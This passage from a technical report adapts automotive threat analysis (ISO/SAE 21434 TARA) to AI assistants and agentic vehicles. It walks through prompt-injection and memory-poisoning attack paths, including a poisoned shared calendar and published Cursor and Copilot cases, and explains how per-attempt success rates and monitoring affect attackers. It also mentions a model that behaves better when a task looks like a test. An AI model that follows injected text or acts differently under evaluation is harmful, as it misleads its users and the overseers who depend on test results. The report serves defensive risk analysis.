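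Feasibility ratings also leave out how likely the model is to take the path. Analysts can reasonably assume that someone among many potential outside attackers will try an easy and profitable attack, but they can't assume the same of a single model. Suppose two assistants have the same abilities and permissions, but one never makes unrequested payments and the other makes one in every ten thousand tasks. Their feasibility ratings are identical, although at a million tasks a day the second would make a hundred such payments. Developers can try to measure this tendency in tests, but if the model makes fewer of these payments when a task looks like a test, the measured rate will be too low.

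Security analysts already deal with insiders, such as an employee who has valid credentials but may be dishonest. Companies limit that risk by requiring a second employee to approve large payments. Having one copy of a model approve another copy's actions provides much less protection, because both copies have the same weights and may make the same choice. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, calls this problem common cause failure, in which two or more elements fail directly because of a single event or root cause.

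As a workable compromise, analysts can use the TARA to find the paths but leave feasibility out of the ranking. They assume that the model will take any path open to it and use the impact to decide which permissions it should have. They estimate the model's tendency to take such a path separately, as something closer to a failure rate than to an attacker's effort. If the developers have no trustworthy estimate for unrequested payments, they can require a person to approve any payment the assistant makes.

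## Assets, damage scenarios and attack paths in an AI system

Before analysts look for attack paths through an AI assistant, they have to decide what counts as part of the assistant. In a TARA, this decision is part of the item definition. Bühl observes in *Item Definition* that many projects spend only a few hours on this step and then weeks on the threats, although the definition limits the quality of the whole analysis.

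### Where the assistant ends

For an assistant that reads its user's mail and makes payments, the item could be the language model alone. It could also be the application, meaning the model together with its instructions, memory and tools. The widest choice includes everything the application can reach, such as the user's mailbox and bank account. Each choice gives a different asset list:

| Asset | Model only | Application | Everything it can reach |
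|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Inside | Inside, or covered by assumptions about a supplier | Inside, or covered by assumptions about a supplier |
| System prompt and context window | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Memory | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| Tool permissions and passwords | Outside | Inside | Inside |
| The user's mailbox, files and bank account | Outside | Outside, behind an interface | Inside |
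| People who receive the assistant's messages | Outside | Outside | Inside |

If the item is the model alone, analysts can examine theft of its weights or tampering with its training data, but they can't write a useful damage scenario for a wrong payment, because a model without tools only produces text. The same limit applies to the perception module that Pavlitska and colleagues analysed, because it neither brakes nor steers.

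If the application is the item, a wrong payment becomes a damage scenario, and analysts can ask who can change the memory or the permissions. But they may now overlook the weights and the training data, which often belong to a supplier. In *Threat Modeling for AI*, Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025) say analysts should state and justify their security assumptions about every AI component they get from others, even if they cannot inspect it. An automotive item definition records assumptions in the same way.

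The widest boundary covers harm to the user's accounts and contacts, but it has no natural end, because an assistant with a web browser can reach most of the internet. *Item Definition*, a glossary entry from Bühl's company, itemis, gives a test for what to include. Analysts include a detail if omitting it could change the assets and threats they list, the attack paths they find, or how they rate them. By this test, they would include the bank's daily transfer limit, because it caps the loss from a wrong payment, but not the bank's internal software unless the assistant can influence it. A sensible item is therefore the application plus the accounts it may use, as far as its permissions extend.

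Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, chose roughly this boundary when they analysed OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They assumed that a developer who runs a small online booking platform uses it to answer customers' emails, edit files, run commands and query the platform's live database. They identified seven assets:

- the passwords and keys for other services
- the messaging accounts
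- the files in the developer's workspace
- the conversation history and long-term memory
- the assistant application itself
- the booking database
- the platform's customers, whom an attacker could deceive with messages sent in the developer's name

The seven assets do not include the weights and training data because the assistant uses a commercial model over the network. Van hamme and colleagues used these assets to derive nine impact scenarios, which correspond to damage scenarios, and rated eight of them high on a scale of low, moderate and high.

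One of the nine, the corruption of booking records, can happen without an attacker. The developer might ask the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days, and the assistant might write a database command that omits the "unpaid" condition and cancels paid bookings too. Van hamme and colleagues rate the impact as moderate if the corruption is accidental and high if it is deliberate. Their method gives the scenario the higher rating, so the accident receives a risk of 6 on their scale of 1 to 9 instead of the 4 it would receive from its own impact rating. In a TARA, the damage scenario does not include the cause. If accidents usually corrupt fewer records than attackers would, the analysts can write two damage scenarios with different amounts of corruption and rate each separately.

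Poisoning the assistant's long-term memory is the only scenario rated moderate. This rating is hard to defend because false memory entries do no damage until the assistant acts on them. The assistant might then leak customer data or corrupt the database, and both of these scenarios are rated high. The problem comes from treating the corruption of a component as damage in itself.

### Lists of components and lists of threats

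Most published methods for AI systems start from components. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) presents an early one, STRIDE-AI, which is based on Microsoft's STRIDE checklist. It sorts the assets of a machine-learning system into data, models, actors, processes, tools and artefacts. For each asset, analysts ask what it is supposed to do and how it could fail, then match each failure to the security property it violates and to one of the six STRIDE threats.

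Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Devices at the stations sign their measurements, so an outsider cannot add false ones unnoticed. But the operator's platform attaches the labels later, before it sends the data for training, so the signatures don't prevent anybody with access to that platform from swapping the labels. An analyst could easily miss this gap by listing only "the model" as an asset, but would find it by also listing the training data and the need to protect its integrity.

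Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues use eight types of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, the criteria for validating and monitoring a model, the results of that validation and monitoring, and hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. The results are included because an attacker can use them to find the model's weaknesses. The researchers also distinguish control over a part from control over the whole. Somebody who can rewrite a tool's description controls all of that description but only part of the model's input, because they can add text to the input but cannot delete the user's request from it. Somebody who can change the training data can influence the model's parameters but cannot set them. A TARA that records only "integrity violated" in these cases would not capture this difference.

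For AI agents, the best-known list comes from OWASP, an open community of software security specialists. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) contains 17 threats in its December version. They fall into four rather different groups:

| What the entry describes | Entries |
|---|---|
| An attack on a component or channel | Memory poisoning, tool misuse, privilege compromise, resource overload, identity spoofing, unexpected code execution, agent communication poisoning, abuse of protocols between agents, supply chain compromise |
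| An attack on or by people | Overwhelming the human in the loop, human manipulation, human attacks on multi-agent systems |
| Behaviour of the AI system | Cascading hallucinations, intent breaking and goal manipulation, misaligned and deceptive behaviours, rogue agents |
| A missing safeguard | Repudiation and untraceability |

OWASP's shorter top ten for agentic applications is just as mixed, listing the attack "memory and context poisoning" alongside the consequence "cascading failures" (Security Boulevard, *OWASP Project Publishes List of Top Ten AI Agent Threats*, 2025).

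*Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants* argues that such categories mix what needs protection with how somebody attacks it. "Memory poisoning" combines a component with an attack method but doesn't specify who is harmed. An attacker could poison the memory of an in-car assistant to obtain the driver's location, frighten the driver with alarming messages, or slant the assistant's recommendations. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the list whether it covers every kind of harm.

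The details of this criticism are partly wrong. It is based on a count of ten OWASP categories (seven methods, two consequences and one mixture), but OWASP's list of agentic threats is longer. One of the two consequences, the disclosure of sensitive information, belongs to a separate OWASP list for language-model applications. OWASP also states that its document follows no particular threat-modelling method and advises readers to choose one. The objection still applies to anyone who uses the list instead of identifying assets. The list does no harm when analysts use it like STRIDE, as a checklist of threats to assets they have already identified.

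The paper's alternative, the AgentHeLLM framework, defines assets as the human values an attack can violate, such as life or privacy, and includes components only in the attack paths. This separates harms from methods, but it doesn't match the automotive vocabulary. In ISO/SAE 21434, an asset must have both value and security properties that someone could compromise. An assistant's memory meets this definition, but a driver's dignity doesn't, because a security property such as availability has no clear meaning for it. In the braking example, the asset is the communication with the brakes, not the driver's life, and the damage is the crash.

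The human values are therefore more useful in the next step, when the analysts write damage scenarios. For each component, they can ask how it could lose its confidentiality, integrity or availability, and then go through the values to see who would suffer. Five components, three properties and seven values give 105 questions, most of which take a few seconds to answer. For the assistant's memory, answering them would produce the three damage scenarios that the single entry "memory poisoning" obscures.

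### Seven kinds of harm on the ISO scale

AgentHeLLM distinguishes four groups of possible victims: the people in the car, the people they know and can contact through the assistant, other road users, and the companies that supply the system. For the people in the car, it derives seven categories from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. For instance, the privacy category refers to Article 12, and the knowledge and belief category refers to Articles 18, 19, 26 and 27. The third column of the table compares the examples with the four impact categories of ISO/SAE 21434.

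| Category | Example | ISO impact category |
|---|---|---|
| Life and bodily health | The assistant keeps asking questions while the driver is on a motorway | Safety |
| Mental and emotional well-being | A false warning of engine failure frightens the driver | None for the fear itself |
| Privacy and personal data | The assistant sends the car's location to an outsider | Privacy |
| Knowledge, thought and belief | Tampered sources lead to biased recommendations | None until somebody acts on them |
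| Material and economic resources | The heating runs at full power and drains the battery | Financial and operational |
| Reputation and dignity | The assistant announces a psychiatrist's appointment in front of colleagues | Privacy |
| Social relationships and trust | The driver's family receives a request for money in the driver's name | Financial, but for the family |

Life, privacy and material resources fit the ISO categories well. Distraction belongs under safety because it can cause a crash. The paper cites research in which drivers' attention took up to 27 seconds to recover after they spoke to a voice system. At 100 kilometres per hour, a car travels 750 metres in that time.

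Damage to reputation fits one of the four categories only if the assistant reveals something private. If it sends an insulting message that the driver never wrote, the driver's reputation suffers although no personal data have leaked, and none of the categories covers the loss. The loss from the request for money is financial, but it falls on relatives who may be at home, and a TARA counts only losses to road users. Analysts of an assistant outside a car have to drop this restriction anyway and write down whose losses they count.

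Fear and false beliefs have no ISO category of their own. Analysts can instead rate what the victim does next, which depends on the situation, as in a HARA. A driver who sees the false engine warning in a car park loses some time, which is at most an operational impact, but the same warning in the fast lane of a motorway may make the driver brake sharply and cause a fatal crash. Analysts should treat these as two damage scenarios. If the driver does not react to the warning but stays anxious for weeks, the ISO categories provide no way to rate that harm.

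A company that considers such harm important could add a category for it, as some companies do for damage to their own assets. It would then have to define all four levels, for example by how long the distress lasts and whether the victim needs treatment. AgentHeLLM has no scale for this, and the Universal Declaration does not provide one either, because it does not rank its rights.

### The path of the content and the path of the trigger

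After identifying the assets and the damage, analysts need to work out the steps between them. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) reviews 66 studies and labels each kind of threat by the part of the system it affects, the boundary it crosses, the security property it violates and the type of system in which researchers have tested it. For example, when an instruction arrives through a tool and leads to an unauthorised action, the tool is the boundary and the model's reasoning is the affected part. These labels distinguish where an attack enters from the damage it causes, but they do not record the order of events, which an attack path requires.

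AgentHeLLM does record the order. It represents a system as a graph with two kinds of node. Actors process input and produce output, such as the assistant, its user or another company's agent. Data sources only store information, such as a mailbox, a calendar or the assistant's memory. Four kinds of edge connect the nodes:

- Read: an actor retrieves data from a data source.
- Write: an actor stores data in a data source.
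- Communicate: an actor starts a conversation with another actor.
- Respond: an actor replies in a conversation that the other actor has started.

The malicious content must travel along these edges from the attacker to the victim, a route AgentHeLLM calls the poison path. The content may lie unread in a data source for months, so the attack also needs a trigger path, the actions that lead the assistant to read it. Two published vulnerabilities have this structure. With the programming tool Cursor, the content sat in a public chat channel until a user asked the tool's agent to look at the channel. With Microsoft 365 Copilot, it sat in an email until an ordinary question caused Copilot to retrieve that email.

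Suppose an outsider can add entries to a calendar that the assistant's user shares with a sports club. The graph has three actors (the outsider, the assistant and the user) and two data sources (the calendar and the assistant's memory). The damage scenario is that the user receives false information about the day's plans and misses a medical appointment. The two paths are:

| Path | Route |
|---|---|
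| Poison path | The outsider writes to the calendar, the assistant reads the calendar, the assistant responds to the user |
| Trigger path | The user communicates with the assistant by asking about the day's plans |

The user's question triggers two steps of the poison path by making the assistant read the calendar and opening the conversation in which the assistant can respond.

Now suppose the assistant also saves a summary of the calendar in its memory. This adds a loop to the poison path, in which the assistant writes to its memory and later reads from it. If the club deletes the false entry, it cuts the original path, but a question a week later can still activate the loop, so whoever cleans up after the attack has to check the memory too. Engineers could cut both routes in advance by keeping the assistant away from calendars that outsiders can write to. If the user needs the club's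 calendar, engineers could instead keep text from shared calendars out of the memory, but this removes only the loop.

The open-source tool that accompanies AgentHeLLM can search larger graphs for such paths. Its main search looks for the poison path with the lowest total weight. Whenever a step needs a trigger, a second search finds the shortest chain of actions that would supply it, and the tool adds that chain's weight to the step. The tool adds no weight for a conversation that is already open.

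These costs count steps and are a poor measure of difficulty, since the tool treats every edge as equally easy to exploit. They can also make an attack look harder than it is. The outsider in the example doesn't have to get the user to ask the question, because the user asks it every morning. The paper describes a way to mark data sources that an actor monitors automatically, but it lists periodic email checking among the cases the tool leaves out. For an assistant that reads all incoming mail, this is the most important trigger. Analysts who draw the graph by hand should mark every source the assistant reads routinely and assume that the attacker needs no trigger there.

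### Threat chains in agentic vehicles

*Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (Eslami and Yu, December 2025) applies OWASP's threats to cars in which AI agents help decide how to drive. It uses an earlier list of 15 threats, which lacked supply chain compromise and the abuse of protocols between agents. The paper's imagined car has two agents. A personal agent talks to the user, remembers preferences and passes on what the user wants. A driving strategy agent turns this into proposals, such as a route or a target speed. Conventional software then checks each proposal against fixed rules for collisions, acceleration and traffic law before it reaches the car's controls.

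Eslami and Yu rate each threat on four factors: its impact on safety, how hard it is to detect, how long it persists, and how far it distorts the system's goals. Each factor scores from 1 (low) to 4 (critical), so the totals run from 4 to 16. Totals up to 7 count as low, 8 to 10 as medium, 11 to 13 as high and 14 or more as critical. They repeat the rating for manual and autonomous driving, each with three levels of agency, meaning how much the agents remember, plan and do by themselves. The table gives the totals for five of the threats:

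| Threat | Manual, low agency | Manual, medium | Manual, high | Autonomous, low agency | Autonomous, medium | Autonomous, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4 | 9 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 15 |
| Tool misuse | 5 | 9 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Misaligned and deceptive behaviours | 7 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 12 | 16 |
| Overwhelming the human in the loop | 4 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Unexpected code execution | 6 | 10 | 13 | 10 | 14 | 16 |

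Two of these totals are added incorrectly. The factors for memory poisoning in an autonomous car with low agency add up to 6. Those for unexpected code execution in a manually driven car with high agency add up to 14, which makes the threat critical rather than high.

Eslami and Yu conclude that autonomous driving makes every threat worse, but their own ratings support this only for most threats. They rate overwhelming the human as slightly less severe in autonomous cars at medium and high agency, which makes sense because the occupants have fewer decisions to make. They rate the agent's manipulation of people the same in both kinds of car.

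The totals cannot replace a risk value under ISO/SAE 21434, because none of the factors measures the attacker's effort. Adding the factors also hides the safety rating, which matters most in a car. A threat with a critical impact on safety and low ratings on the other three factors scores 7, which counts as low. Analysts could reuse the safety factor as a first estimate of impact and keep the other three as notes.

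The chains of threats are more useful than the totals because they show how an attack on one part of the car can affect another. In one chain, an attacker plants false preferences in the personal agent's memory, the agent misinterprets what the user wants, and the driving strategy agent plans for the wrong goal. In another, an attacker uses a forged identity to send false traffic messages that cause needless detours. A third starts with an altered road sign or a false sensor signal, which then affects the agents' reasoning. The remaining chain starts with a detail that an agent made up, such as a road closure, and so needs no attacker. It would have to move from a TARA to the safety analysis unless somebody provoked the error.

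In a small experiment with Llama 3.1, an older open language model, Eslami and Yu added one false entry about a speed restriction to the personal agent's memory. The target speeds in eight driving situations fell from 80–90 to 30–60 kilometres per hour, even when the user was in a hurry. In a second experiment, false information from roadside equipment reduced the target speed from about 90 to 36 kilometres per hour on a highway and from 45 to 9 in a residential area. The safety check approved all these speeds because they were within its physical limits.

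Eslami and Yu treat the results as unwanted but physically safe. That is doubtful, because a car that slows to 36 kilometres per hour on the highway may be hit from behind. The check evidently had no rule about driving much slower than other traffic. The first experiment also fits AgentHeLLM's graph well, with a poison path that runs from the attacker through the memory and the personal agent to the driving strategy agent. Engineers need the edges between these nodes to decide where to put a barrier, and a chain of threat names leaves those edges out.

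### What analysts can claim to have covered

For a conventional control unit, analysts can list the interfaces and the messages that each one accepts. The navigation unit in the standard's headlamp example has a Bluetooth connection, a cellular connection and a link to the gateway, and an attack tree can have a branch for each. The tree may still be incomplete, because the Bluetooth software could contain an undiscovered flaw, but once someone finds the flaw, engineers can close that path by repairing it.

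An attack on an assistant can come through the same channels the assistant needs for its normal work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that user messages, system prompts, retrieved documents, tool outputs and messages from other agents can all carry hostile instructions. Engineers cannot close these channels without making the assistant useless. In the OpenClaw case, the assistant's job is to read customers' emails, so Van hamme and colleagues keep the likelihood of manipulation through email rated high, whatever other protections they add. Even when analysts have listed the channels, they cannot list every text that might arrive through them.

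Published methods fill in the branches from catalogues of known attacks. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that the completeness of their trees depends on the catalogues and the analyst's knowledge. They add that the structure makes gaps easy to locate, because analysts can see which objectives and impact scenarios a newly discovered technique affects. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which also uses attack trees for language-model systems, finds that earlier work offered no systematic way to identify the nodes of a tree. Mauri and Damiani consider it infeasible to list every failure at the first attempt and want analysts to keep updating the list.

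There is also no correct answer to check a finished analysis against. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) present a tool that suggests threats for 72 kinds of AI asset. They had no perfect threat model to test it against, so they asked participants to recreate one that experts had made for a healthcare platform. Agreement with the experts is reassuring, but the participants and experts may have missed the same threats.

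The catalogues also reflect what researchers have chosen to study. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 17 papers on attacks through retrieved documents and only five on attacks through messages between agents. Baek and colleagues looked closely at 22 studies with published code, data or other material. Most concerned prompts, memory or tools, usually with a single agent, and fewer covered attacks that persist over long periods or spread among several agents. An analyst who finds few known attacks on a channel should not conclude that the channel is safe.

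The analysts can still make claims that cover unknown texts by assuming that any text the assistant reads may take complete control of its next action, and then working out which actions remain possible. With six sources of text and five kinds of action, they have thirty pairs to examine. For each pair, they record whether conventional code blocks the action, only the model's training guards against it, or nothing does. Where code blocks it, they can make a claim such as "No incoming email can cause a payment above 100 euros unless the user confirms the recipient and amount in the bank's own app." This claim holds for every possible email because it does not depend on how the model reacts.

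In the OpenClaw case, one such barrier was read-only access to the booking database, which reduced the risk of corrupted records from 6 to 3 regardless of what the assistant had read. Customer data was harder to keep confidential because the assistant had several ways to send data out. Cutting network access from the environment where it ran commands left the risk at 9, the maximum, because the assistant could still send messages. Only restricting both the recipients of its emails and the links in its replies reduced the risk to 3.

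Such a claim holds only if the lists behind it are complete. Analysts can easily overlook sources such as file names, error messages and tool descriptions, so they should compare their list with the assistant's configuration and with logs of what the model received. They also have to trace text through the assistant's memory, because an email that cannot trigger a payment today may leave a note that affects a payment next week. They should count a tool that runs arbitrary commands as every action its account is allowed to perform. AgentHeLLM, like any graph drawn in advance, assumes a fixed architecture. If the assistant can find and contact new agents while it is running, the claim holds only when conventional code restricts it to an approved list of agents.

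This kind of coverage includes the assistant's actions, but not what it tells its user. In the case of the false calendar entry, the assistant used no dangerous tool. It only read a calendar and answered a question, and no permission setting can block that without removing the function. For damage scenarios that work through false information, the analysts can list the sources and the people who can write to them, and test how often the assistant passes on false entries. However, they cannot claim to have covered every text that would mislead it.

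## Attack feasibility: rating an attacker's effort against a model

After listing the attack paths through an AI system, analysts rate the feasibility of each one based on what an attacker would need, such as time, skill and equipment. Feasibility differs from likelihood, which also depends on how many people want to attack and how often they try. For example, almost anyone could break a shop window with a brick, so the attack is highly feasible, but it is unlikely in a quiet village where hardly anyone tries.

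The effort an attack takes is easy to confuse with its likelihood. Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe attack potential, a common measure, as the effort needed to mount a successful attack, and add that a lower value means a higher likelihood of success. That holds only if somebody attempts the attack, which analysts usually assume for a widely used product. They can estimate effort from the system itself, but nobody has reliable figures on how many people plan to attack a new product.

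### The three approaches in Annex G

Annex G of ISO/SAE 21434 gives three example methods for rating feasibility, and Breier and Hou list the values for each. The simplest method uses only the attack vector, which is the kind of access an attacker needs. It rates feasibility as high for access over a network, medium for access from an adjacent network, low for local access, and very low for physical access.

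Another approach borrows four measures from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to grade software flaws, and multiplies them:

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

V stands for the attack vector, C for attack complexity, P for the privileges the attacker must already have, and U for whether a user must act. Each is a number below 1, and larger numbers mean an easier attack. The score E can reach 3.89 for a network path, and any score up to 1.05 counts as very low feasibility.

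The attack-potential approach comes from ISO/IEC 18045, a standard for evaluating the security of IT products. Analysts choose a level for each of five factors and add up the points:

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; longer: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
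| Knowledge of the item | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

More points mean more effort and so lower feasibility. A sum of 0 to 13 gives a high rating, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, working out how to exploit it and carrying out the attack. A proficient attacker is familiar with the system's security behaviour, while an expert also knows the relevant algorithms, hardware, tools and attack techniques.

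The points are a convention, and some of the steps are uneven. Increasing the time an attack takes from one month to six adds 13 points, more than going from public to strictly confidential knowledge. Abouelnaga and Jakobs list 10 points for up to six months instead of 17. An attack that takes an expert five months with public information, unlimited access and specialised equipment would score 20 on their scale (low feasibility) and 27 in Annex G (very low). *PSP Framework* (2023), which proposes an alternative risk assessment method, objects that the standard's fixed weights can produce misleading results. This objection applies to companies that copy the table unchanged, since the values are examples and a company may use its own.

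*Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (ud din and Ahmed, 2026) shows how much a rating can depend on what analysts assume an attacker must know. The paper compares two simulated attackers who falsify a car's reported position in its lane. One has confidential design data, and the other has only recordings of normal traffic on the car's network. Both push the car about 1.25 metres off course, which is more than the lane's half-width of 0.9 metres. The attack using design data scores 21 points, which rates as low feasibility, while the other scores 8, which rates as high. For a severe impact, that difference raises the risk value from 3 to 5. The knowledge factor accounts for only seven of the 13 points between the scores. The other six come from time and expertise, because the second method is also simpler to carry out.

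Analysts could make the same mistake with a learned model. They might rate an attack as hard because the weights are secret, even though an attacker can learn enough to carry it out by sending the model inputs and observing its answers.

### Physical access and public knowledge

Breier and Hou examined how the three approaches rate hardware attacks, in which an attacker measures or disturbs a chip or reads its memory through a debugging port. The attack-vector approach rates all of these very low by definition. The CVSS approach also rates them all very low, because V is 0.20 for a physical path and the other three measures multiply to at most 0.556, so E cannot exceed 0.91. Both approaches therefore give the same rating to an open debugging port that exposes a fleet-wide key and to a key inside a tested security chip. Breier and Hou also looked at ten published attacks on car components.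 All ten succeeded, and both approaches would have rated them all very low.

The attack-potential approach has no such ceiling, but its result can depend more on the assumed attacker than on the chip. One of Breier and Hou's examples is an electromagnetic pulse that makes a control unit accept unauthorised software when it starts up or installs an update:

| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Sum | Feasibility |
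|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, with unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower who owns the car or a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a workshop | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower who must remove and refit the unit unnoticed | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

A follower is someone who repeats a known attack. If the impact is major, the risk value of this one path ranges from 1 to 4. Two competent teams could disagree about whether the unit needs better protection because one imagined a researcher and the other a car owner with a downloaded procedure.

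Attacks on cameras and road signs are also hard to classify under the attack-vector approach, because the attacker touches the sign but not the car. An analyst who classes a sticker on a stop sign as a physical attack has to rate its feasibility very low, which gives a severe impact a risk value of 2. Another analyst might treat the camera's view of the sign as an adjacent connection and rate the feasibility medium, which gives a risk value of 4. The vector categories come from computer networks, and neither "physical" nor "adjacent" fits a pattern that reaches the camera as light.

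Attack potential is a better way to rate the sticker attack. Someone who prints a published pattern needs less than a day, no special skill, public information and an ordinary printer. The sign stands on a public road, so the window of opportunity adds at most a point or so, and the feasibility rating is high. That rating assumes the pattern works on this car's detector, at this distance and in this light, which can't be determined from the table. Breier and Hou exclude sensor spoofing from their reference values and say that it needs its own interpretation of feasibility. A carmaker would have to test such patterns on its own cameras to claim a lower rating.

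### One weakness, two ratings

The gap between a first attacker and a follower can be even wider for a learned model. Suppose somebody discovers a wording that makes a mail assistant forward private messages, then publishes it. The levels below are an illustration, not measurements:

| Factor | First discoverer | Points | Someone repeating the published method | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to six months of experiments | 17 | Less than a day | 0 |
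| Specialist expertise | Expert in language models | 6 | Layman | 0 |
| Knowledge of the item | Restricted details of the assistant's tools | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited, using the attacker's own account | 0 | Unlimited, since anyone can send the user an email | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised computing hardware | 4 | An ordinary computer | 0 |
| Sum | Very low feasibility | 30 | High feasibility | 0 |

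If the privacy impact is major, the risk value rises from 1 to 4 on the day the attack is published, although the developer has changed nothing. Someone repeating a published attack on the assistant may need only to copy a paragraph, while repeating one on a car still takes a component, some equipment and manual skill.

Carmakers can slow down attackers who copy an earlier attack by giving each vehicle its own cryptographic keys, so that a key taken from one car does not work on another. Developers of AI assistants rarely have an equivalent, because all copies of a model version share the same weights. An attacker can also practise on a personal account, as a hardware analyst would on a spare control unit. Differences in instructions, tools and memories may make an attack fail for some users, but the developer has to test this before counting it as protection.

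The CVSS approach has trouble separating such attacks. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* cites a finding that CVSS scores vary too little between individual attacks on language models. For example, a malicious email sent to a mail assistant that reads every message automatically arrives over the network and requires no privileges or user action. It scores 3.89 if the analyst rates the attack complexity as low and about 2.22 if the analyst rates it as high, with no value in between for an attack that works half the time.

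*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* scores whole attack paths through a healthcare assistant, including ordinary break-ins that happen before the attacker manipulates the model. Where no catalogued vulnerability matches a step, the analysts state an assumption and score that. Scores can differ more when paths are longer, but the score for a path that consists of a single email still depends on the analysts' assumption.

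### An attack that works once in a hundred tries

An attack on conventional software often works reliably once somebody has got it right. Attacks on language models may succeed only some of the time, because the model's output varies. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 63 percent after 100 attempts and 99 percent after 500. The Annex G table has no factor for the success rate or the number of attempts.

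Breier and Hou count retries through elapsed time, which has some effect on hardware ratings. One published attack on an instrument cluster took about 300,000 attempts over three days to extract the complete firmware. Three days score 1 point, while a few hours would score 0. An attacker with a script can send an assistant 500 messages within a day, which scores 0, so an attack that works 1 percent of the time gets the same rating as one that works every time. This is almost right for a patient attacker with unlimited tries, but wrong for an attacker who gets only one.

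Independence between attempts is also a strong assumption. If a developer has removed all randomness and the context is identical, sending the same message again is usually pointless. New wordings may all fail for the same reason. An attacker can also learn from each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed than the formula predicts.

A developer can reduce the number of tries. With a limit of 20, the probability of at least one success at p = 1 percent is 18 percent. Monitoring has a similar effect if it leads to a block. Suppose the operator notices a share d of the failed attempts and blocks the attacker after the first one noticed. The attacker then succeeds before being blocked with probability

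p / (p + (1 − p) × d).

This comes to about 17 percent if d is 5 percent, and about 2 percent if d is 50 percent. Neither measure helps much if the attacker can perfect the message on another account or on a private copy of the model. A limit per user also doesn't help against an attacker who sends one message to each of 10,000 users and can expect about 100 successes.

Ud din and Ahmed point out that the five factors also leave out detection. In their lane-keeping simulation, an attack built from recorded traffic and four cruder attacks all had a risk value of 5. The car's monitors flagged at most 2.4 percent of the data samples during the recorded-traffic attack, but the best monitor flagged between 66 and 100 percent during each of the cruder ones. Ud din and Ahmed propose multiplying impact and feasibility by the share of samples that the best monitor misses. This lowers the risk value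 to 4.91 for the recorded-traffic attack and to between 1.00 and 2.35 for the others.

Measuring detection is a good idea, but this formula lowers the risk value too much when a monitor raises an alarm. One of the cruder attacks blocked the position data. A monitor detected it at once, and the risk value dropped to 1.00, the minimum, although the simulated car still left its lane for about a second. An alarm reduces the risk only if the car or its driver can do something useful in time. The share of flagged samples also differs from the probability of detecting the attack. The simulation produced 1,000 samples a second, so a monitor that flags two thirds of them would raise an alarm almost immediately.

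### Measured effort and expert judgement

Analysts might avoid some of these arguments by measuring an attacker's effort. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried this with a network that recognises German road signs. They manipulated half of the training images so that a hidden pattern would make the network misread a sign. Accuracy on the manipulated data fell from 94 to 6 percent. They recorded that the attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds of running time, and used 9 percent of a desktop processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

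Schröder and Breier found no way to combine these figures into one value for effort, because steps, seconds and gigabytes have no common unit. Annex G gets a single number by fixing in advance how much each factor counts. Schröder and Breier instead kept three values for effort and one for damage, to be interpreted separately. They report a damage value of 4.62 as the sum of four inverted accuracy measures, but that sum cannot exceed 4, because each measure is at most 1, and the published figures add up to 3.89.

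The measurements also cover the easier part of the attack. Schröder and Breier used an existing software toolbox, so the measured time excludes inventing the method, and they already controlled the training data. In Annex G, 17 minutes and a gaming computer would score 0 for time and 0 for equipment. A real attacker would first have to get manipulated images into a supplier's data set, and replacing half of it unnoticed would be very hard. That difficulty belongs under window of opportunity, which Schröder and Breier did not measure.

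Window of opportunity is also the factor that practitioners disagree about most. Breier and Hou cite a report from industry that analysts understand it very differently and that attack-potential ratings often fail to reflect reality. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues estimate the window of opportunity by simulation instead of asking experts. For a mail assistant, logs of how many strangers' messages reach the model each day could provide a comparable estimate.

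Where analysts cannot measure, they can at least record how confident they are. Benyahya, Collen and colleagues (2025), in *TARA 2.0 for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, found that six of the seven steps in a TARA depend on expert opinion. Their method gives each attack path an objectivity index, the mean of four scores between 0 and 1:

- certainty, meaning how confident the experts are
- peer review, meaning whether several groups did the analysis
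- measurable tools, meaning whether the experts used metrics or automated tools
- impartiality, meaning whether their employers might bias them

In a trial on the driving computer of a level 4 vehicle, impartiality was scored 0.5 because the experts came from vehicle manufacturers. Falsifying satellite positions received a higher certainty score than linking data to a passenger, because researchers have documented the first attack better.

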